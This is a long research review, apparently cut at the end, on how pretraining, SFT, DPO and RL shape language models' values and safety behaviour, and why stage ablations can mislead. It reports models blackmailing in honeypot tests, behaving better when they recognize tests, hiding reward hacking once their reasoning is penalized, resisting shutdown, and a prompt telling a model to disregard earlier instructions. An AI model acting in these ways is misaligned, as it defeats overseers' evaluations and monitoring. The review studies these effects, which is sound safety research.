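Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of tempting situation, and a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations of each kind. A honeypot test covers one kind. Developers train on similar scenarios until the test shows 0%, but the model's behavior in the other nine kinds doesn't change, so the overall rate is still 18%. Before the training, the test gave a good estimate of the model's conduct elsewhere. The main effect of the training was to stop the test from detecting the fault.

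These numbers are invented, but Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern. Training on scenarios like the test lowered honeypot misconduct without reducing misalignment on their held-out automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such scenarios, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers. A zero on a blackmail test doesn't show that a model would avoid any of these.

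How far a value carries over may also depend on superficial features of the training data. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took RL prompts containing harmful requests and added descriptions of tools the model never needed, along with longer and more varied system prompts, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. Mixing these versions into training made honeypot scores improve somewhat faster. Perhaps without them the model had learned to apply good conduct only to plain chats. An ablation that tested the model only in plain chats would miss this difference.

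### Why an irrelevant sentence can help

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the success of their best datasets to the reasons those datasets contain, but they report no control that adds a similar amount of unrelated text. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) included such a control in a much simpler experiment, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems whose solutions put the final answer in `\boxed{}`, and counted how often the model boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. The training sets differed only in the sentence at the start of each response.

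| Opening sentence in the training responses | Non-mathematical answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in `\boxed{}`." | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other filler sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

Comparing only the first two rows would credit the stated reason with 84 points, but its content adds only 32 points over the sentence about a larger set of problems and 73 over the weakest filler. The result therefore depends on which neutral sentence is used for comparison. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why the sentence about a larger set of problems reaches 62.5%. They don't treat it as inert, because it may encourage the model to see every request as a problem that needs a formatted answer.

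Removing an ingredient therefore doesn't prove that its content mattered, so a team also needs a control like the neutral stage described earlier. For the advice data, the team could have Claude rewrite the responses to the same length for an unrelated purpose, such as clarity. If misconduct then stayed near 19%, the constitution's content would be a much more likely explanation than rewriting in general.

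The stated reason seems to teach more than a fixed sequence of words. When the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training objective, the model still boxed 97.4% of its non-mathematical answers. In a similar model, the effect persisted when the reason could appear in any of the first five sentences. But boxing is a formatting rule, so its spread to nearly all non-mathematical answers shows that carry-over alone doesn't prove that a model has learned a value.

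De la Fuente and Conmy also tried two behaviors closer to values. For animal welfare, they compared responses that gave welfare reasons with "stripped" ones that made the same recommendations for practical reasons. In one pair, both responses recommend moving a harmless spider outside, one because the spider may have morally relevant experiences and the other because this avoids a mess. Models trained on the welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts and still answered coding questions normally. But the judge scored the concern expressed in the text, which is also what differed between the training sets. The result shows that a kind of justification carried over, but it gives less evidence about the models' choices.

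The other behavior was self-preservation. An auditor model talked with each trained model for up to eight turns in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. Training on explicit first-person reasons to keep running produced the strongest resistance. The stripped responses in this experiment still argued for keeping the system running, on grounds such as the cost of switching, so the results compare two kinds of reasons.

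### Harmless training can erase a behavior

De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether the effects of alignment training survive further training, using two released versions of Qwen3-32B. Earlier researchers had trained both versions to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence, partly to reduce self-interested misconduct. One had only alignment SFT, on responses written by Claude. The other had midtraining on synthetic documents before alignment SFT. De la Fuente and Conmy trained both versions further on generic instructions answered by the original Qwen3-32B, and measured misconduct in scenarios about murder and exfiltration (taking data out without permission).

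Misconduct rose back toward the original model's level in both models. At its worst point, the version with only SFT had lost 88% of its improvement, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Both models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, went up, so a team that watched only capability benchmarks would have thought the extra training was an improvement.

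The timing of the harmless data seems to matter. In related runs, mixing such examples into the alignment data from the start left misconduct at 4%, while adding them afterwards left it at 41%, roughly the original model's level. The 41% figure comes from a separate, older series of runs, but the difference is very large.

Before the extra training, misconduct was 12.3% without midtraining and 4.3% with it. An ablation at that point would credit midtraining with an 8-point reduction but would not measure its apparent role in making the behavior last. Developers who plan an RL stage after alignment SFT therefore need to measure the effect again after RL. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements from their constitution documents persisted through RL on harmlessness tasks.

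### When a stage helps the model recognize tests

A model that can tell when it is in a test may behave better there than elsewhere. If a stage makes the model better at recognizing tests, its misconduct score can fall without any change in how it behaves the rest of the time. Let $r$ be the share of test scenarios the model recognizes, $m_1$ its misconduct rate when it recognizes a test, and $m_0$ its rate when it doesn't:

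$$\text{measured misconduct} = r\,m_1 + (1-r)\,m_0$$

Suppose $m_1$ is 5% and $m_0$ is 25%. If the model recognizes 10% of the scenarios, measured misconduct is 23%. A stage that raises recognition to 80% lowers measured misconduct to 9%. Removing that stage would raise measured misconduct by 14 points, and a developer might conclude that the stage had taught good conduct, although the stage changed neither $m_1$ nor $m_0$.

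Training can make a model behave differently when it believes it is being evaluated. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints to Python code only during evaluations. (Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data a program expects.) The model then added them when the prompt said it was under evaluation, or when it could infer this. The behavior was harmless, but a model might learn in the same way to behave well only during tests. Training on thousands of honeypots may well cause this, because it teaches a model to recognize honeypots as well as how to act in them.

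Using a model that predates a test, as Kutasov and colleagues did, rules out only that the model read about that test in pretraining. The model may still notice that a scenario is contrived. Researchers can make scenarios more realistic, or compare misconduct between runs where the model mentions a test and runs where it doesn't. Neither method is complete, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. De la Fuente and Conmy had a judge score test awareness and realism in their self-preservation scenarios, but did not use the scores to exclude any.

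### When a stage hides the evidence

A stage can also remove the sign that researchers use to detect a behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to earn reward without properly doing the task, to a model's written reasoning. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

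Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared in the reasoning. Signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Counting words would therefore have suggested a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

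In a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports blaming the penalty for the decline, since mentions might otherwise have fallen for another reason during training. A team that removed the penalty and scored honesty by reading the model's reasoning would get the conclusion backwards, because the penalized model would look more honest. Checking the solutions avoids this problem, as long as the checker can recognize a shortcut without the model's help. Consistency tests likewise lose much of their value once a stage has trained a model directly on what it says about itself.

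## Which stage sets a model's values, on current evidence?

Studies published since late 2025 seem to conflict. One attributes a model's values to SFT, another to pretraining, and a third shows RL changing a model's behavior on dozens of tests. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the experiments varied and held fixed.

### Stances during SFT and preference optimization

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models express during training. They trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, using SFT and then preference optimization. At regular checkpoints they asked each model 550 value-laden questions five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer expressed support, opposition or neutrality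 toward the topic. "Drift" is the change in one of these average probabilities between two checkpoints, so it measures the stances a model states rather than its dispositions.

SFT moved the stances quickly. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with most of that rise in the first 9% of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became only 0.01 more neutral and 0.15 more supportive. These shifts match the datasets. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Since both runs began from the same base model, the contrast is good evidence that the choice of SFT data changes the opinions a model states, even when the data wasn't built to teach opinions. WildChat's neutrality probably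 comes from GPT-3.5, in which case Llama picked up a trait of the model that wrote the responses it trained on.

The researchers then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. They describe the resulting drift as minimal to none. Their figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut:

| Change in probability of a neutral answer | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
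|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

SimPO raised support on immigration by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 reported in the paper as an effect of SFT on Alpaca. So preference optimization had a smaller effect than SFT on WildChat, but calling it "minimal" understates it.

To find out why the drift was small, Bhatia and colleagues looked at the preference pairs. The chosen and rejected responses mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, so they provided little signal for changing the model's stances. The team then built pairs that differed in stance, using a Qwen model to write one response supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one with the supporting responses labeled as chosen and one with the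 labels reversed.

When the chosen responses supported immigration, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 toward support in Llama 3 3B. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model toward opposition, but not far enough to make opposition its main stance. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction (0.00 and −0.02). Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and PPO did move the stances more when they weakened the penalty. The PPO result may therefore not apply to Olmo 3's RL stage, which has no such penalty.

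The DPO result shows that preference optimization can change a model's stances a great deal. The earlier null result arose because UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF contain few disagreements about values. If a developer removed a DPO stage trained on UltraFeedback and saw no change in the model's opinions, that would show that training on UltraFeedback had little effect on them, not that DPO would have little effect with other data.

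This explanation works less well for the other two algorithms, SimPO and PPO. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18 with UltraFeedback and by 0.15 with the pairs built to raise it. PPO raised it by 0.11 with UltraFeedback and not at all with the new pairs. If a lack of contrast had been the main limit on these algorithms, the new pairs should have moved the model further than UltraFeedback did. The two experiments may have started from different SFT models, or ordinary preference data may shift stances indirectly, for instance by rewarding an agreeable tone.

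### SFT alone on Gemini

In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal 2026 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied much larger models. They ran SFT with Gemini's usual mixture on the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also been through the later stages, including RL.

Some tests posed dilemmas in a single prompt, and a grading model judged whether Gemini made the wrong choice and whether it seemed aware of being tested. Others measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat on the timing. The team also ran the SFT-only and production models on 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The two models scored about the same throughout, which surprised the team.

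In the earlier notation, this finding is $v(\{\text{SFT}\}) \approx v(N)$. It supports the claim that SFT, on top of Gemini's pretraining, is sufficient for the measured level of safety. It also means the later stages had little net effect on these averages. A developer who wants to change Gemini's conduct therefore has good reason to start with the SFT data, as the team plans to do.

The team did not run RL directly on the pretrained models, so the comparison can't rule out that RL alone would have made them just as safe. In that case, SFT and RL would hide each other's effects, like the interchangeable stages described earlier.

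The result also doesn't show that RL had no effect. Equal averages can hide changes in opposite directions, and RL may have changed behavior in long autonomous tasks that these tests don't cover. The post gives no scores for the models before SFT, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, and the team credits the combination. The team doesn't extend the finding to other model families and expects that it could change in later versions of Gemini.

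Bhatia and colleagues cite the Gemini result as a sign that their own finding extends to safety. The two results agree, but the experiment with the synthetic pairs suggests caution. Gemini's RL stage may have left safety unchanged because its rewards had little to do with safety, just as UltraFeedback had little to do with immigration. The post does not describe those rewards.

SFT can also push related behaviors in opposite directions. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tests Olmo 3 32B at successive training stages on questions with a planted answer. The model adopted the planted answer most often after SFT. SFT also caused the largest fall in concealment, because the model often worked out the correct answer, noticed the conflict and wrote that it was giving in. After DPO, the model gave in less often but hid it more. Whether DPO made Olmo 3 more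 honest therefore depends on which rate a researcher reports. The paper makes no claim about models other than Olmo.

### Changing the pretraining data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data, which neither Bhatia and colleagues nor Google DeepMind did. They trained four base models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The baseline used ordinary web text. A second model used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

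The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers had generated synthetic documents about similar scenarios for 2,671 of them, typically thousands per question, and none for the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Base model | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
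|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second column is better evidence, since the first comes close to training on the test. The fall from 40% to 6% shows that the documents about aligned AIs affected answers to questions nobody had written documents for. The documents about misaligned AIs had no such effect.

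All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's recipe. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on the aligned documents did so 9% of the time. Pretraining data can therefore change how a small model chooses between described actions, and the change can persist through a standard round of SFT and DPO.

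That doesn't show that pretraining matters more than post-training. The safety examples in the SFT and DPO data are mostly about users making harmful requests, while the test is about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the model with aligned documents got slightly worse during post-training. Post-training data aimed at deception and power-seeking might have closed the gap. The experiment also had no RL stage and only one training run per condition, because each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

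The effect may not be specific to pretraining. When the researchers added the aligned documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout training. A company could add such documents to a finished base model and call it midtraining. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and reduced a blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In both cases, the kind of data seems to matter more than what the stage is called.

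### Values that enter through the reward model

Pretraining can also influence a later stage through the reward model, because developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". When one developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version variants of "Love".

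The same split appears in the language models themselves. Let $p$ be the probability that a Gemma model gives a word as its answer, and $q$ the probability that a Llama model gives it. Christian and colleagues scored each word by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The logarithms measure how much more Llama favors the word, and the first factor keeps words that neither model would produce from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of assistant models from the two families. The broader difference between achievement and relationship words also appeared in the two pretrained models that were checked, so post-training did not create it.

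They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama assistant and a small Gemma assistant, using the same data and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Mitigating the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two even after 100,000 pairs.

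So identical preference data can produce reward models with different values, depending on the starting model. The study did not train assistants with these reward models, and one-word answers are a narrow measure, so it is uncertain how much of the bias users would see. But the finding complicates stage ablations, because if removing an RL stage that uses such a reward model changes the assistant's values, part of the removed influence came from the reward model's pretraining.

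### Written reasoning

Several stages affect how well a model's written reasoning reveals why it acted as it did. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures two abilities that make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Base models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also increased this ability. RL and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

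draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. A correlation across models doesn't isolate pretraining as the cause, but the link makes sense, since better prediction of text requires more computation between one word and the next.

Even if pretraining causes much of the problem, later training can reduce it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra post-training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's output. Earlier training had made the reasoning of the three models tested harder to monitor, and the extra stage improved monitorability in all three.

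### RL that rewards good conduct

The Gemini comparison found little net effect from the stages after SFT, but an experiment at OpenAI shows that RL can have a large effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with realistic conversations in areas such as health, law and engineering. In these conversations, they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risk. They trained a baseline model from the same starting point with the same amount of compute, but only on the standard mixture.

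The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that the team had not built from the training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version, where all the replacement conversations were about health, the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400. An improvement in programming after training on health conversations is much better evidence that the model learned values than an improvement on more medical questions would be.

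The original model differed from the baseline in both its training conversations and its reward. To separate their effects, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. On ten representative tests, this model did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the original improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on what the reward favored.

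More refusals explain part of the change in behavior. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But in cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Some of the remaining change could be due to the model recognizing that it was being tested. On 16 tests built from real user traffic, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, though the model improved on 14 of them.

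Oddly, the new model also gained 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and 4.7 on a science test. Rewarding caution and honesty may have broad benefits, or the two runs may have differed by chance, since the paper's error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs. An unusually weak baseline run could have inflated every comparison. For the alignment results, the control run is evidence against this, because it scored close to the baseline on the ten tests.

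The paper's evidence that the gains last is weaker. After further training on bad medical advice, the new model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had had no RL training, so, as the researchers acknowledge, ordinary RL might have given the same protection.

### RL from four starting points

An ablation of RL usually starts from one checkpoint. Kutasov and colleagues instead ran RL from four snapshots of a small Claude model, using tasks that reward harmless behavior:

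| Snapshot | Constitution documents | SFT before RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic chat and agent data |
| 2 | Yes | The same generic data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality data on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | Answers about the model's own values |

Kutasov and colleagues tracked the model's behavior in honeypot scenarios, its knowledge of the constitution and its results on a broad automated assessment during each run. The advantages from the documents and the better SFT data persisted and, they report, interacted positively with RL. Removing RL would therefore have a larger effect in snapshot 3's pipeline than in snapshot 1's.

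The cleanest comparison is between snapshots 1 and 2, which differ only in the documents. Snapshots 3 and 4 combine the documents with special SFT data. No snapshot had that SFT data without the documents, so the experiment can't show what effect the SFT data would have had alone.

Kutasov and colleagues also use these runs to explain why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests. They considered three causes: harmlessness training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, other training had generalized badly, or safety training had left a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favor the third, because safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chat without tool use, and because alignment improved during RL even from snapshot 1. That improvement is good evidence against the first cause but much weaker evidence against the second, since these RL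 runs used only harmlessness tasks, not the mathematics, programming and other tasks that might have caused the problem.

### Which disagreements are real?

Studies of SFT and pretraining seem to disagree mostly because their designs differ. Bhatia and colleagues changed the SFT data and kept the base model fixed, while Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining data and kept the SFT data fixed. Both found large effects, and both results can be true of the same pipeline. The studies also measured different behaviors: the first looked at opinions on subjects such as immigration, and the second at choices by AI systems about deception and power.

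The speed of a shift doesn't show whether SFT taught the stance either. A stance that shifts in the first 9% of SFT might be newly learned, but the persona selection model would also predict such a quick shift.

The results on RL also seem to conflict less once we compare what each study measured. Google DeepMind measured how Gemini's existing later stages affected safety scores, while Jagadeesh and colleagues measured what RL can do when some of its rewards target good conduct. A company could find both results in its own models. On present evidence, SFT seems to set most of a model's measured defaults when the later stages contain little that is relevant to them, and preference optimization or RL can change those defaults when their data or rewards address the same behavior.

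Findings differ more substantially on whether later training erases earlier gains or adds to them. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, harmless fine-tuning erased much of an earlier improvement in conduct. Christian and colleagues found that more preference data narrowed the difference between starting models. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, RL added to earlier gains. The most likely explanation is that this RL rewarded the same kind of conduct as the earlier training, while de la Fuente and Conmy's fine-tuning data was unrelated to it. Nobody has tested this by continuing from the same checkpoint with each kind of training.

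The effect of stories about bad AIs is also unresolved. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that science fiction teaches models to expect misconduct from an AI, but they only added stories about good AIs and never varied the number about bad ones. Tice and colleagues trained one of their four models on extra documents about misaligned AIs. It was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline. They suggest that post-training can more easily target a behavior the model has seen often. When they added such documents late in base-model training, however, the harm lasted through post-training. An ablation of these documents could therefore show that they help or harm the finished model, depending on when in training the model saw them.

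Tice and colleagues have released their base models, so researchers can test SFT against pretraining more directly. A team could train both the baseline and the model trained on aligned documents on each of two SFT datasets, one with good conduct in the tested situations and one without, and then run the same RL on all four resulting models. This would measure the effect of each stage, and their interaction, on a single behavior. It would still cover only one order of training, whereas Liu and colleagues compared five training paths in their study of opinions.

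## Does a stage's effect depend on what came before it?

Two models with the same benchmark scores after SFT sometimes change in different ways during the same DPO stage, because earlier training left a difference that the scores don't show. Researchers call this interaction between stages path dependence. Developers can miss it because they usually rely on benchmark scores to decide whether a model is ready for the next stage. Path dependence also limits how far a stage ablation's result applies to other pipelines.

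### The last text before post-training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested for path dependence directly in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an older and smaller relative of Olmo 3, taken after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each copy trained on 500 million more tokens from a single source: general web text, web text with a different filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and AI conduct, or safety text. The safety text describes harmful requests, gives unsafe draft answers, and then criticizes or revises them. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included some refusals, followed by the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

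After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests, averaged over three tests, and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. Their scores for instruction following and general ability were also about a point apart. DPO then lowered refusal in both branches as a side effect, since the preference pairs mainly rewarded helpfulness. Lu and colleagues call the loss erosion:

$$E = R_{\text{after SFT}} - R_{\text{after DPO}}$$

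DPO lowered the refusal rate $R$ by 32.2 points in the web-text branch and 24.0 points in the safety-text branch, to about 57% and 64%. Because DPO is the last stage, a developer could measure the same drops by removing it. The measured effect would differ between the two pipelines even though the DPO stage is identical in both.

The branches were not perfectly matched before DPO. No other branch differed significantly from the safety-text branch, but with three seeds per branch that is weak evidence that they were equal. A joint test of all six branches gave $F = 3.3$, slightly above the 5% threshold of about 3.1. Still, the safety-text branch started lower and ended higher, so a higher starting point can't explain the result. Keyword matching doesn't seem to explain it either, because a refusal classifier found a similar gap.

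The content of the final window mattered, but it isn't clear which part. The text about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, yet it gave no consistent protection. Lu and colleagues suggest that refusals grounded in reasoning about harm may be harder to erode. The synthetic educational text complicates this explanation because it was chosen as a control without safety content, yet after DPO that branch's refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety-text branch's.

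The position of the safety text also mattered. Two further branches trained on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders, with the same total amount of safety text. Averaged over the three tests, DPO lowered refusal by 20.9 points when the safety text came last and by 35.9 points when it came first, so the amount of safety text alone doesn't determine how much refusal survives DPO.

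The gap also appeared when GRPO replaced DPO. The researchers rewarded models from the two main branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 in the safety-text branch. On a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. Both branches learned the arithmetic equally well, so the safety-text branch didn't keep more of its refusal simply because it was harder to train.

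The effect shrinks when the final window is a smaller share of training. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, the window is about 1% of earlier training, and the difference in erosion was 9.1 points before the researchers removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. At 504 billion tokens, the difference was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so it may be zero. At 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. Later checkpoints differ in other ways, so the researchers also shortened the window at the early checkpoint. A window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none.

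Olmo 3's midtraining is about 1.7% as long as its pretraining, so a final window of this relative size is realistic. However, only a small part of Olmo 3's midtraining mix concerns safety, and the experiment covered only models with about 1 billion parameters.

This result is evidence about refusal more than about values. The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. Which branch was more sycophantic depended on the scoring method, and tests of stated values showed no consistent pattern.

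### Five paths through the same opinions

Unlike Lu and colleagues, who varied what came before post-training, Liu and colleagues varied the order of the post-training stages. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, have different majority answers. They built eleven training mixtures in which the share of answers from the first group, $p$, ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order.

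The agreement score compares the number of test questions on which the model gives the first group's answer, $n_1$, with the number on which it gives the second group's, $n_2$:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how much more one-sided the model is than its training data:

$$\text{Amp} = \begin{cases} \text{Agr} - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr} & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

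Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the model gives 90 Democratic answers and 10 Republican ones. Its agreement score is 0.9 and its amplification is 0.2, or 20 points. Part of such a gap can come from counting only the model's most likely answer, because a model that gives the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would have an agreement score of 1. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank but did not disappear.

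On questions that the training data covered, average amplification was 4.4 points when GRPO came after DPO and 12.9 when DPO came after GRPO. Putting DPO last produced more amplification in eight of nine combinations of model and topic. But swapping the order also changed which algorithm received the unbalanced data, because every stage before the last used a balanced mixture. Comparing paths with the same last stage is a better way to measure the effect of earlier training. The table shows amplification in points, averaged over three topics.

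| Last stage, unbalanced data | Earlier stages, balanced data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | SFT | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| GRPO | SFT, DPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| DPO | SFT | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| DPO | SFT, GRPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 |

In Llama and OLMo, putting a balanced DPO stage before GRPO removed about 70% of GRPO's amplification. In Qwen, the same stage seems to have increased the amplification, but that difference may be chance, since repeated GRPO runs on Qwen with the same mixture varied by about 7 points.

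Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the drop. After balanced SFT, the models' average confidence in their answers was below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and balanced DPO raised it to about 0.7. A more confident model gives the same answer more often, so in more of GRPO's groups all the answers earn the same reward and provide no training signal.

### Why balanced DPO can leave a preference in place

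The same study tested whether more training can remove a model's existing preference. It started from eleven Llama checkpoints, trained with SFT on data mixtures ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT brought every checkpoint to equal agreement at some mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. Balanced DPO left the checkpoints close to where they started.

The training objectives predict this difference. SFT does best when the model gives each answer the same probability that it has in the data, so balanced data pulls the model toward even odds from any starting point. DPO measures change relative to the checkpoint it starts from. If a share $q$ of the pairs prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$, its objective is highest when

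$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With balanced pairs, the last factor is 1 and the model keeps its original odds. The experiment used $\beta = 0.1$, so a 60–40 split would multiply the odds by about 58, which also helps explain why DPO amplifies small imbalances. A model that favors one answer by 1,000 to 1 would become neutral if the other answer were preferred in about two thirds of the pairs. This roughly matches the experiment, where the checkpoint trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO with 60% Democratic pairs and became neutral at 70%.

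Real training may stop well short of this optimum. DPO's learning rate was also 40 times lower than SFT's, which probably helped preserve the starting preference, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO would leave a preference intact at every setting.

When training included both DPO and GRPO, some preferences could not be balanced by any final mixture. With GRPO last, this happened in 4 of 11 Llama checkpoints, 5 Qwen checkpoints and 8 OLMo checkpoints. With DPO last, it happened in 3 Llama checkpoints, 7 Qwen checkpoints and no OLMo checkpoints. Which order makes preferences easier to remove therefore depends on the model.

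Earlier training also affected how easily a model changed its answers. The next table covers Llama models that had a Democratic preference after two stages. It gives the share of their Democratic answers that flipped to the Republican answer under each of two interventions. One was a prompt telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. The other halved the last stage's change to the weights.

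| Preference after the first stage | Flipped by the prompt | Flipped by halving the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The 59% is expected, because the last stage had reversed a Republican preference and halving that stage undid part of the reversal. It is harder to explain why models that had switched from Republican to Democratic resisted the prompt better than models that had been Democratic all along. Some of the difference may come from how strong the final preferences were, since "Democratic" covers every agreement score above 0.6.

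The models also may not have learned opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had partly learned to favor certain option numbers. The study is good evidence that earlier stages change how a learned tendency responds to more training, but weaker evidence that the tendency is a value.

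### Diversity in two branches of Olmo 3

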